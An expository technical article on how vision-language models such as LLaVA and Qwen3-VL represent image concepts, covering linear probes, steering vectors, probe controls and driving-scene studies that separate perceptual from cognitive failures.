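# Finding and steering image concepts in vision-language models with linear probes

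## How an image becomes vectors inside a language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Such models caption photographs, answer questions about charts and transcribe scanned documents. Most open VLMs combine an existing image encoder with an existing language model that was trained only on text. A small component between them converts the encoder's output into vectors (lists of numbers) of the size the language model accepts. The language model receives the image only as these vectors, which it processes much as it processes words.

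Researchers can therefore look for the contents of an image inside the language model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to tell from the vectors whether the photograph shows, say, a dog. Steering means adding a vector while the model runs so that the model describes something the photograph does not show. Both techniques come from work on text-only language models and rely on an assumption about how networks store concepts.

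### From photograph to next word

Suppose a user gives a VLM a photograph of a dog on a beach and asks what animal it shows. Liu, Li and colleagues introduced LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), and it is a convenient example because most open VLMs share its general design.

The photograph first goes through the vision encoder. LLaVA uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5, a later version, cuts a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches and, as *Imp* (2024) describes, returns 576 vectors, one for each patch. The encoder's layers let every patch exchange information with every other, so the vector for a patch on the dog's ear also carries information about the rest of the dog, and perhaps about the beach.

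The projector then maps the encoder's features $Z$ to vectors $H$ that the language model can take as input. In the original LLaVA, it is a single matrix $W$, so $H = WZ$. For LLaVA-1.5, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer perceptron (two linear maps with a non-linear function between them) and found that this improved the model. In both versions, each output vector has the same length as a word embedding, the vector that represents a piece of text at the language model's input. The model is trained to give correct answers, which does not require the projector to place the vector for a patch of dog near the embedding of the word "dog", even though the two have the same length.

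The 576 projected vectors then take their places in the input of the decoder, the language-model part of the VLM, in one sequence with the text. These positions are the image tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 the decoder is Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). After the last layer, only the vector at the last token, the final position of the prompt, determines the next word. The model compares it with an output vector for each entry in its vocabulary. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of the word $y$ after the context $x$ is

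$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\right),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector and $\gamma(y)$ the output vector of the word. If "dog" wins, the model writes it, appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next word.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the projection matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they kept the encoder frozen but trained the language model along with the projection matrix. LLaVA's decoder is therefore a text model with some further training on images. It may represent a dog in a photograph by reusing the text model's representation of the word "dog", or the second stage may have created a separate representation.

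### The residual stream

Inside the decoder, each position in the sequence has one vector that passes from layer to layer. The layers do not replace it. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so the vector is a running sum, and researchers call it the residual stream, after Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A decoder layer performs two such additions. With normalisation left out, and in the form that the reading notes *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) give, they are

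$$x' = x + \sum_{h} h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x').$$

Here $x$ is the stream entering the layer, each $h$ is an attention head, and $m$ is a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Only the attention heads can move information between positions, such as carrying "dog" from an image token to the position where the model produces the answer.

Steering is possible because each layer adds its output to a running sum. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 10 stays in that sum and becomes part of every later layer's input, unless a layer cancels it by adding its opposite.

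In a decoder, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, because the model is trained to predict the next piece of text and could otherwise copy the answer. If the question follows the photograph, the question tokens can use information from all 576 image tokens, but the image tokens have no access to the question. Their vectors are therefore the same at every layer whether the user asks about the dog's breed or the weather, so one pass per image is enough to collect them for any number of questions. But Liu and colleagues placed the image before or after the first question at random during training, and when the question comes first, the image tokens can use information from it.

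Experimenters can look for visual information at more than one token position. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) took activations from both the image tokens and the last token, because visual information must reach the last token before it can affect the answer. They also cite an attention study by Kaduri and colleagues, which found that the last token attends mainly to text. This suggests that visual information moves in two steps, from the image tokens to the words of the question and then to the last token.

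### Concepts as directions

The assumption behind probing and steering goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split it into two claims: that each concept lies along a one-dimensional line in the space of activations, and that the model's state is a sparse sum of such concepts. As a formula,

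$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. Most of the $f_i$ are zero for any given input. The number of concepts can far exceed the number of dimensions, provided the directions are close enough to perpendicular that they barely interfere. For the beach photograph, the stream at some image token might contain a large multiple of a "dog" direction, a smaller one of "sand", and nothing at all of "pizza".

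People mean different things when they say that a concept is linear. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) separates three readings: the concept occupies a subspace, a linear probe can detect it, or an intervention along its direction changes the model's behaviour. The definition in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* is of the third kind, since it requires that adding a multiple of the direction to the model's vector raise the probability that the concept holds. A probe can succeed even when that condition fails, because it may pick up information that the decoder never uses. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". The evidence for it comes largely from text. The examples in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) are places, dates and the truth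 of statements, so the hypothesis still needs to be tested on images.

The one-dimensional claim has a known exception even in text. Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. The circle needs two dimensions, and rotating the axes cannot split it into two features that are independent or that never occur together. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circle for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues still call the feature linear in a weaker sense, because the circle lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace.

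In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between the days mean anything. They moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also tested whether the gaps encode the time of day. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and moving along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The model appears to have seven separate states that happen to sit in a ring, so steering from one meaningful activation to another can pass through regions that have no meaning in the model.

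### The basic tools

Below, $x$ is a residual-stream vector at some layer, either from one token or averaged over all image tokens.

- *Linear probe.* A linear classifier that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model to predict a label. It computes $z = Wx + b$, with one row of $W$ for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Each concept needs labelled examples, which Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, count as the method's main drawback.
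- *Difference in means.* The average activation on examples with a concept, minus the average on examples without it: $v = \bar{x}_{\text{dog}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no dog}}$. This gives a candidate for the concept direction without any training.
- *Steering vector.* Any vector $v$ that an experimenter adds to the activations while the model runs, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, in order to change the output. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Differences in means often serve as steering vectors, but $v$ may come from elsewhere.
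- *Logit lens.* A way of turning an intermediate activation into words: one multiplies it by the output vocabulary matrix, as if the current layer were the last, and looks at which words score highest. It needs no labels, but it can only show what the output vocabulary expresses at that layer.
- *Sparse autoencoder (SAE).* A network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Training minimises $\lVert x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the number or size of active entries. The columns of $D$ are the directions. They arrive without names, and someone has to inspect the images and texts that activate each one. If the same concept activates it in both, it counts as a multimodal feature.

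Researchers also use zero ablation, setting some activations to zero to see whether the output depends on them. This shows where the model uses information, but not which concept the information represents.

### Where designs differ

A recipe that works on LLaVA may need changes on another VLM, partly because models differ in what an image token covers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each two-by-two square of encoder features into one token. Other models cut large images into tiles. The high-resolution version of LLaVA-1.5 encodes the tiles separately and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image. The dog can therefore appear in two sets of image tokens, and editing only one set leaves the other intact.

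Qwen3-VL, which uses a design named DeepStack, also departs from the rule that the image enters the decoder once. Besides supplying the usual tokens at the input, it takes features from three intermediate encoder layers, passes them through separate projectors, and adds them to the image tokens' vectors at the first three decoder layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, according to Theodoridis and colleagues, these features come from encoder layers 6, 12 and 18, while layer 24, the final layer, supplies the ordinary input. A probe on the ordinary projector output alone misses three of the four sets of image features. If probe accuracy rises over the first few decoder layers, the reason may be these added features rather than the decoder's own processing.

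How much the later entries matter seems to depend on the model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph, for example changing a red bus to blue, and fed the altered version either to the input only or to the later entries only. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, changing the input altered 65 to 74% of the answers about the object's colour, while changing the later entries altered none. In the original DeepStack model, changing the input altered 5% of answers and changing the later entries altered 63%. Qwen's later entries can also affect answers, though. On synthetic images of stripes, later features with a conflicting orientation switched 20% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers when the input was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred. A finding about where one model in this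 family represents colour therefore needs checking before it is applied to another.

Flamingo, which Liu and colleagues mention as an alternative to their projector, departs further from LLaVA's design by leaving image tokens out of the sequence. It adds gated cross-attention layers, in which the text positions draw directly on the encoder's features. There is therefore no image position at which to train a probe or add a vector. Most of the methods below depend on LLaVA's design.

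### Three questions

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) brings together the main questions of the subject in a study of LLaVA-NeXT, a later member of the LLaVA family. The questions are whether a linear classifier can detect a concept in the vectors that an image produces, whether changing those vectors along the concept's direction changes what the model writes, and whether images and text use the same direction, so that one taken from the word "dog" would also work on a photograph of a dog.

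## Training a linear probe on image activations

The classifier in a linear probe is ordinary logistic regression. Choosing the training images and which token positions to read is harder, because these choices determine what a high or low score can mean.

### Choosing the images

The easiest source of training images is an existing labelled collection such as ImageNet, where each photograph has one of 1,000 object labels. It covers many concepts without new labelling. But the background often varies with the object. Dogs tend to appear on grass and pizzas on tables, so a probe can score well by detecting the background.

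VLMs can make the same mistake, naming an object because its surroundings suggest it. To exclude such cases, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) erased each object from its photograph and filled the hole with plausible background. The study kept an image only if the models named the object in the original but not in the erased version.

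Counterfactual pairs deal with the problem more directly, because the two images differ only in the concept of interest and the background gives no clue to the label. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered theirs in CARLA, a driving simulator that can draw the same street with and without a pedestrian. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, made pairs from real photographs of construction sites to test whether VLMs represent how close a worker stands to an excavator. Zhou removed every worker from a photograph, filled the gaps, and pasted the same cut-out worker back in, near the excavator in one copy and far from it in the other. Both copies went through the same editing, so traces of the editing should not reveal the label.

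Editing photographs takes far more work than using a simulator. Only 80 of Zhou's first 500 pairs passed manual inspection, and the main reason for rejection was that the pasted worker was too small to identify. Zhou enlarged the workers, inspected the new versions and ended with 355 pairs. Theodoridis and colleagues could produce 500 images per class at each distance in the simulator, but its textures are simpler and its objects less varied than those on real streets.

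### Extracting the activations

The experimenter runs each image through the frozen model and saves the vectors at every layer. Theodoridis and colleagues saved the output of every encoder and decoder layer and of the projector between them. The encoder layers matter because probing only the decoder cannot show whether the decoder computed a concept or received it in its input.

They also saved the decoder's final output after its last normalisation. Only one linear step follows, the comparison with the output vocabulary, so if the last token does not hold a concept in linear form here, the concept cannot affect the next word. A failed probe at an earlier layer is weaker evidence that a concept has no effect, since the concept may be present in a non-linear form that later layers can still use.

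Saving the vector for every image token at every layer takes a lot of storage. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers and uses 576 tokens per image, each with 4,096 numbers per layer. That is about 75 million numbers, or 300 megabytes per image at 32-bit precision. A probe on all the image tokens of a single layer would have 2.4 million inputs. Researchers therefore usually reduce each layer to one vector, which cuts storage to half a megabyte per image.

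### From many tokens to one vector

The most common reduction is mean pooling. If $h_{l,t}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$, and $T$ is a set of positions, the pooled vector is

$$\bar{h}_l = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} h_{l,t}.$$

When $T$ contains all the image tokens, a successful probe shows that the concept is present in the image's vectors, wherever the object is. But a small object may be hard to detect in the average. In the photographs that Schaumlöffel and colleagues used, the tokens overlapping an object made up about 8% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens (46 of 576). The other 530 add variation unrelated to the object. The driving scenes are harder still, because a pedestrian 30 metres away fills only about 0.2% of the image (49 by 92 pixels out of 1,920 by 1,080). However, the encoder passes information between patches, so tokens outside the object may also carry information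 about it.

Averaging also discards the arrangement of the tokens. Suppose each vector were the sum of a content part and a position part, $h_t = c_t + p_t$. Moving the dog from the left of the picture to the right would then only rearrange the content parts among the positions, leaving the average unchanged. A probe on the average can distinguish left from right only if the model has combined content and position, so that some tokens represent "dog on the left" as a single concept. Theodoridis and colleagues call this explicit encoding. They call the encoding implicit when the information lies only in which tokens hold which content.

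To detect implicit encoding, they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the results into a vector of twice the length:

$$\bar{h}_{\text{regions}} = [\,\bar{h}_{\text{left}},\ \bar{h}_{\text{right}}\,].$$

The experimenters chose the dividing line so that the two parts would differ between the classes. Because they supplied the notion of left and right, a high score shows only that the layer preserves enough of the image's layout for a later layer to work out the answer, not that the model has a direction for "left".

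A third choice is the last token, which needs no averaging. A probe trained on its activation shows what image information has reached the position where the model begins its answer. That activation depends on the prompt, so the same photograph gives a different vector when the question changes.

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, compared these positions in three VLMs of 13 to 32 billion parameters. They used yes-or-no questions about simple shapes, words, document pages and charts, such as whether an image of the word "Spencerian" reads "Spencerlan". At each layer, they trained separate probes on the last token and on the averages of the image tokens, the question tokens and all tokens. Probes on the last token were usually the most accurate, while those on the image tokens stayed near 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

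The image tokens may still have contained the information. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest two explanations for the result: averaging diluted local detail, and the image came before the question. The prompt order alone may explain it. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that in most current VLMs, image tokens precede the question and cannot attend to it. The correct yes-or-no answer depends on the question, so a probe restricted to the image tokens lacks information it needs. Testing image tokens fairly requires a label that describes the image itself, such as "contains a pedestrian".

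*Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (2026) describes an alternative to pooling, which is to train a separate probe for every position at every layer, with all images resized so that the positions match. Comparing accuracy across positions shows whether particular tokens specialise or all tokens store information about the whole image. But those probes were small neural networks with two hidden layers, so their success does not show that a concept is represented linearly.

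### Standardising and fitting

Some entries of the pooled vector vary far more than others, which makes fitting uneven. The usual remedy is to rescale each entry $j$:

$$\tilde{h}_j = \frac{\bar{h}_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over the training images. Including the test images in these statistics would let information about them leak into training. The probe's weights then refer to rescaled activations, and anyone who wants to use them for steering has to convert them back.

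The probe's class scores, or logits, then become probabilities:

$$z = W\tilde{h} + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training images, where $y$ is each image's correct class.

When a linear classifier has more inputs than training examples, it can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The decoder probes in the driving-scene study have 4,096 inputs and learn from 400 images per class, so their accuracy on those images is not evidence that they learned the concept. Zhou added a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. Kawasaki and colleagues used about 75,000 to 100,000 training examples per task and trained on each example only once.

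### Selecting and testing

Choosing settings such as the learning rate requires a validation set separate from the training and test images. Theodoridis and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5, kept the probe with the highest validation accuracy, and measured its accuracy on the test set. They repeated this ten times and reported the average.

The choice of layer needs the same care, because the best of several dozen test scores is partly due to luck. Zhou picked the layer where the near-or-far probe scored highest and reported its score on the same set of pairs. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B this was decoder layer 21, with a score of 0.82, so the probe ranked a randomly chosen near image above a randomly chosen far one 82% of the time. Picking the layer this way may have made the score slightly too high, although each image's prediction came from a probe that had not trained on that image.

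Zhou obtained those predictions by dividing the pairs into five groups and testing on each group a probe trained on the other four. Both images of a pair stayed in the same group, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a construction site from training. For most tasks, Theodoridis and colleagues trained on eight CARLA towns, validated on a ninth and tested on a tenth, so the probe had to work on streets that were not in its training data. Only three towns had suitable narrow roads for the task about which side of the road a pedestrian walks on, so for that task they used two towns for both training and validation and the third for testing.

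The test sets had only 50 images per class at each distance, so the researchers also calculated the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for every score on their standard pooled vectors. On average, it was about 8 percentage points below the measured accuracy. The ten repetitions don't reduce this uncertainty, because they all used the same test images. A difference of a few points between neighbouring layers may be noise, but the largest jumps in the study are many times that size.

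### Correcting for chance

An accuracy of 90% is a greater achievement with five classes than with two, because guessing gives 20% in one case and 50% in the other. To compare such tasks, Theodoridis and colleagues calculate how much of the distance between chance $a_c$ and perfection the observed accuracy $a_o$ covers:

$$a' = \frac{a_o - a_c}{1 - a_c},$$

with $a' = 0$ for anything below chance. For two classes, 90% becomes $(0.90 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80$. For five classes it becomes $(0.90 - 0.20)/0.80 = 0.875$. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet the correction hardly matters, since chance is only 0.1%.

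### A thousand object classes in LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues trained probes on the activations of LLaVA-NeXT 7B to classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At each decoder layer they tested, they averaged the residual stream over all image tokens and trained a single linear layer on the result.

Five image-recognition networks served as a comparison. DINO and DINOv2 are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without labels. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions, and ResNet-152 learns from labelled photographs. Probes throughout LLaVA-NeXT's decoder performed about as well as classifiers trained on the features of self-supervised networks such as DINO.

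A linear probe can therefore read the class of the main object from the decoder's activations, even though the decoder is a language model that was trained on images late. The decoder may have done little to make this possible, because LLaVA-NeXT takes its image features from CLIP, which already separates objects well. The result is evidence that the projector and the decoder preserve that information. Theodoridis and colleagues cite a similar finding by Zhang and colleagues, in which probes on a VLM's last decoder layer matched probes on its vision encoder.

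ImageNet is also a favourable case for mean pooling. Most of its photographs show one prominent object, so averaging dilutes the object's signal only slightly, and backgrounds typical of a class can also help the probe. Small objects, object counts and positions are harder, and the driving scenes test all three.

### Driving scenes, layer by layer

Theodoridis and colleagues studied five VLMs with 2 to 4 billion parameters because the computers in cars cannot run larger ones. Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are general-purpose models. The two versions of VST had extra training on spatial tasks, and DriveFusionQA had extra training on driving. The images showed the object of interest 5 to 50 metres away and covered four kinds of concept, with two tasks for each.

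The table gives the range of uncorrected accuracies across the six models at the shortest distance, which is 10 metres for the pedestrian's side of the road and 5 metres for everything else. The decoder column comes from additional probes that Theodoridis and colleagues trained on only the last token.

| Task | Chance | Last encoder layer | Last decoder layer, last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50% | 93–100% | 95–100% |
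| Traffic barrel present | 50% | 94–99% | 100% |
| Number of pedestrians, 0 to 4 | 20% | 61–74% | 82–89% |
| Number of barrels, 0 to 4 | 20% | 74–95% | 96–98% |
| Which of a truck's blinkers is on | 50% | 53–58% | 89–100% |
| Pedestrian's side of the road | 50% | 63–74% | 98–100% |
| Direction a pedestrian walks | 50% | 56–71% | 61–67% |
| Direction a bicycle moves | 50% | 70–86% | 75–87% |

The percentages in the rest of this account are chance-corrected.

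Probes that detect whether an object is present perform at chance in the earliest encoder layers and almost perfectly by the middle to late ones when the object is up to 20 metres away. They do worse at 30 to 50 metres. This gap appears in the encoder, and the decoder narrows it somewhat. For pedestrians at 50 metres, the score in Ovis2.5 rises by 32% between the first and last decoder layers. Barrels are harder to detect than pedestrians at long range, perhaps because they are smaller or rarer in training data.

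In InternVL3.5, but not the other models, scores for distant objects fall in the last encoder layers and recover a few layers into the decoder. InternVL3.5 encodes large images as separate tiles, and Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that it needs those decoder layers to combine information from the tiles.

Accuracy at counting objects climbs in the encoder, stays level through the first decoder layers and then jumps. For pedestrians at 10 metres, Ovis2.5's score rises from 67.6% at decoder layer 12 to 87.8% at layer 16, then levels off. Before rescaling, these scores correspond to 74% and 90% of images classified correctly. Barrels are slightly easier to count, probably because they stand in a neat row while pedestrians can overlap.

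*Spatial relation.* Probe scores change most sharply on the blinker task. With averaged image tokens, probes score near zero throughout the encoder. At short distances, the score then rises from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the decoder, though somewhat less in DriveFusionQA. Probes that pool the left and right image tokens separately reach about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL at 5 metres, well before the jump. The encoder therefore retains the bright light's position, and the decoder appears to turn it into an explicit "left" or "right". From 20 metres on, too little of the layout remains for this to work.

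The pedestrian's side of the road is easier to detect, as expected for a larger object. Ovis2.5's encoder reaches about 76% even with averaged tokens. With separate regions, the encoder scores are nearly perfect at short range.

*Orientation.* Probes struggle to detect a pedestrian's walking direction at every stage of every model. With separate pooling, they find some signal at 5 metres in the middle encoder layers, mainly in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but it weakens later in the model. A bicycle's direction is easier to detect up close, perhaps because the bicycle is larger, but accuracy falls to chance at 20 metres or more. At short range, the encoder sometimes preserves the layout that indicates direction, but the decoder does not make the direction explicit as it does for the blinkers. The extra spatial or driving training in VST and DriveFusionQA made little difference to these patterns.

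### Where the mid-layer jump takes place

It is tempting to read the jumps for count and blinkers as the moment when the image tokens acquire these concepts. The probes cannot show that, because their input in the decoder joins the image-token average to the vector at the last token:

$$f_l = [\,\bar{h}_{l,\text{image}},\ h_{l,\text{last}}\,].$$

The accuracy of the combined probe can jump because the image tokens have changed, because information has arrived at the last token, or both.

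Several facts point to the last token. The table shows that by the final layer, this token alone is enough to identify the blinker in 89 to 100% of images. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the decoder improves on the encoder because it has access to the question and can use it to locate the relevant object. If the image came first in their prompts, as is usual, the question could influence only the last token and the text before it.

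The image tokens may still contribute, since the decoder keeps processing them and could make a concept explicit in them without any information about the question. Separating their contribution from the last token's would require training separate probes on the image tokens and the last token at every decoder layer. Kawasaki and colleagues trained such probes for their document questions, but here the labels would need to describe the image.

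## Checking what a high probe score shows

At 5 metres, a probe on InternVL3.5's last token correctly identified which of the truck's blinkers was lit in 99.9% of the driving scenes. When asked the same question, InternVL3.5 answered correctly in 50%, no better than guessing. A high probe score is direct evidence only that the activations contain information about the concept. Separate tests are needed to show that the information lies along a direction belonging to this concept and that the model uses it.

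| Claim | Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | Retrain the probe on shuffled labels | The real probe scores no higher than the shuffled ones |
| It lies along a direction for the concept | Compare probes across objects, and try them on a new kind of image | The weights are unrelated, or accuracy drops to chance |
| The model uses it | Compare the probe with the model's answers, and erase the direction | The answers are wrong, or erasing changes nothing |

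### Shuffled labels and untrained models

A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) therefore argues that probe accuracy means little without a control task, an idea it takes from Hewitt and Liang. A control task keeps the inputs and replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. In the simplest version, the researcher shuffles the labels among the images, retrains the probe and tests it on held-out images.

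A single probe trained on shuffled labels can score well by luck. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) repeated the shuffling and retraining 1,000 times for each probe on 14 frozen vision encoders, using the same training and test split each time. This gives the range of scores that the procedure produces when there is nothing to learn. The range also shows the effect of unbalanced classes. If 90% of the images contain no pedestrian, a probe that always answers "no" scores 90%, and many of the shuffled probes will too.

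Shuffling the labels does not reveal whether a probe relies on a misleading background. It breaks the link between grass and the label "dog" as thoroughly as the link between dogs and that label, so a probe that detects grass will still score much higher than its shuffled-label versions. Only the choice of images, such as counterfactual pairs, guards against this problem.

Another control retrains the probe on a model with random weights. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) applied it to language decoders given text inputs: Python code that draws rectangles and trapeziums, with the lines in random order. They trained probes to predict how many of each shape the code would draw. Probes on the trained decoders clearly beat probes on a randomly initialised one, so their scores depended partly on something the decoders had learned in training. But probes on the decoders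 of Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral scored about the same as probes on the text-only models they came from, so these probes detected no benefit from training on images.

With image inputs, the random-weights control tests something slightly different because the encoder is still trained. The untrained decoder adds random numbers to a running sum that still contains the encoder's features, so a probe may well detect "dog" in it. That would mean the concept was already detectable in the features the decoder received, without any decoder training.

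### Comparison with the vision encoder

Training the same kind of probe on the encoder shows more directly what the decoder contributes. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B and its CLIP encoder. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a linear classifier reached 85.2% on CLIP's features and 77.1% on the decoder's last layer, averaged over all tokens. On Caltech101, which has broad object categories, the two scores were almost equal (97.6% and 97.3%). On a dataset of car models, the decoder scored 82.8% and the encoder 91.5%.

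As with LLaVA-NeXT, the decoder seems mostly to have preserved class information that CLIP had already made readable.

The missing 8 points may still be present in a later layer, in a form that suits a linear classifier less well. For this reason, *Seen but Unsaid*, citing Xu and colleagues, cautions against adding up differences in probe accuracy between layers as if they measured lost information. Another result from Zhang and colleagues also suggests that the information isn't lost. When they trained only LLaVA's projector on ImageNet and left the decoder unchanged, the model's written answers reached 85.7% accuracy.

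All the decoder's information about an image comes from the encoder, so a higher score for the decoder probe than for the encoder probe means that the decoder has made this information easier for a linear probe to read. The blinkers are the clearest example, but the encoder's score there also depended on whether the pooling kept left and right separate. A comparison between encoder and decoder therefore holds only for the pooling method used.

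### Whether the direction belongs to the concept

If a model has a direction for "something is present", a probe for pedestrians and a probe for traffic barrels should have similar weights. Theodoridis and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity,

$$\cos(w_a, w_b) = \frac{w_a^\top w_b}{\lVert w_a \rVert\, \lVert w_b \rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They used the probes from the last layer, at the shortest distance, and kept only the weights for the last token. A counting probe has one row of weights per class, so they took the row for "two" minus the row for "one".

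Probes for the same concept were generally more similar to each other than to probes for other concepts. The weakest match was for orientation, where the similarity between the pedestrian and bicycle probes was at most 0.20 in any model. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so 0.20 is probably not chance, but it is still weak evidence for a shared "facing left" direction. It isn't strong evidence against one either, because the pedestrian probes were right only 61 to 67% of the time, so their weights must be very noisy.

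InternVL3.5's probes detected pedestrians and barrels almost perfectly, but the weights of the pedestrian and barrel probes were much less similar than in the other models. Theodoridis and colleagues speculate that InternVL3.5 represents which object is present more than whether any object is present. If so, a "presence" probe trained on pedestrians detects pedestrians rather than presence in general, and testing only one object would not have revealed this.

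The probes may also be highly similar because both presence questions call for "yes" or "no", in which case the direction they share at the last token is partly the difference between those two words. Repeating the comparison at earlier layers, or with questions that call for different words, would help separate the concept from the answer.

The other check was whether the probes transfer to real photographs. Theodoridis and colleagues took probes trained on simulated scenes at 5 metres and applied them, without retraining, to street photographs from the nuScenes driving dataset that show pedestrians about 5 metres away.

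| Model | Pedestrian present (168 photographs) | Number of pedestrians (52 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 81.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 89.9% | 61.5% |
| VST, supervised fine-tuning only | 97.6% | 90.4% |
| VST, with reinforcement learning | 97.0% | 75.0% |
| DriveFusionQA | 97.6% | 82.7% |

A probe that had learned the simulator's textures or its way of drawing pedestrians should have failed here. No probe failed, although the counting scores come from few images. Qwen3-VL's 61.5% is 32 of 52 photographs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48 to 74%.

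The check covers only half the concepts. The researchers could not use the nuScenes annotations to search automatically for matching blinker or side-of-the-road photographs, and they left out orientation because its probes had already failed in the simulator. The near-perfect blinker probes have therefore not been tested on photographs of real trucks.

### Perceptual and cognitive failure

Theodoridis and colleagues compared probe results with the model's answers, training the probes only on the last token's final vector so that both would be based on the same numbers. They called a wrong answer a *perceptual failure* if the probe could not read the concept from this vector, and a *cognitive failure* if it could.

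The cases below are from the shortest distance for each task.

| Model | Task | Probe | Model's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Lit blinker | 99.9% | 100% | No failure |
| InternVL3.5 | Lit blinker | 99.9% | 50% | Cognitive |
| DriveFusionQA | Pedestrian's side of the road | 99.0% | 63% | Cognitive |
| InternVL3.5 | Number of barrels | 96.1% | 74.2% | Cognitive |
| VST, with reinforcement learning | Direction a bicycle moves | 87.0% | 38% | Mostly cognitive |
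| Qwen3-VL | Direction a pedestrian walks | 60.5% | 45% | Perceptual |

The line between the two kinds is not sharp, as the bicycle example shows. A "perceptual" failure can also come from the decoder rather than the vision encoder, if the decoder doesn't make explicit what the encoder preserved, as happened with walking direction at close range.

It may seem odd that a probe can succeed on the very vector from which the model answers wrongly. But the model's choice between two words is itself a linear classification. With $\lambda$ for the final vector and $\gamma$ for a word's output vector, the model prefers "left" to "right" when

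$$\lambda^\top(\gamma_{\text{left}} - \gamma_{\text{right}}) > 0,$$

while the probe decides by whether $w^\top \lambda + b > 0$. The probe's $w$ and $b$ come from training on this one task. The model has to use the word vectors it already has, with no adjustable threshold. It can go wrong because $\gamma_{\text{left}} - \gamma_{\text{right}}$ is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the images differ. Or it can go wrong because the score does shift with the blinker but stays on the same side of zero, so that the model writes the same word every time.

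There is evidence of the first problem in counting. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) compared the subspace from which probes read the true count with the one from which they read the model's own output, and found the two substantially misaligned.

The model also chooses from its whole vocabulary of about 150,000 entries, several of which may mean nearly the same thing. Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether near-synonyms take probability away from the right answer. They trained a classifier on the model's output scores, with a penalty that made it use only a few vocabulary entries. In many cases, the classifier closed most of the gap by relying on variants of the expected words, such as "tw" where the answer was "two". In others, it found nothing useful or relied on unrelated entries. Competition between similar words is probably one of several causes of the gap.

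The size of the gap also depends on how the model is tested. Ovis2.5 identified the lit blinker every time when the prompt listed the possible answers, but only 50% of the time when the researchers asked the question without listing them and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right". Under the second method, the model counts as a severe case of cognitive failure, although it made no errors under the first.

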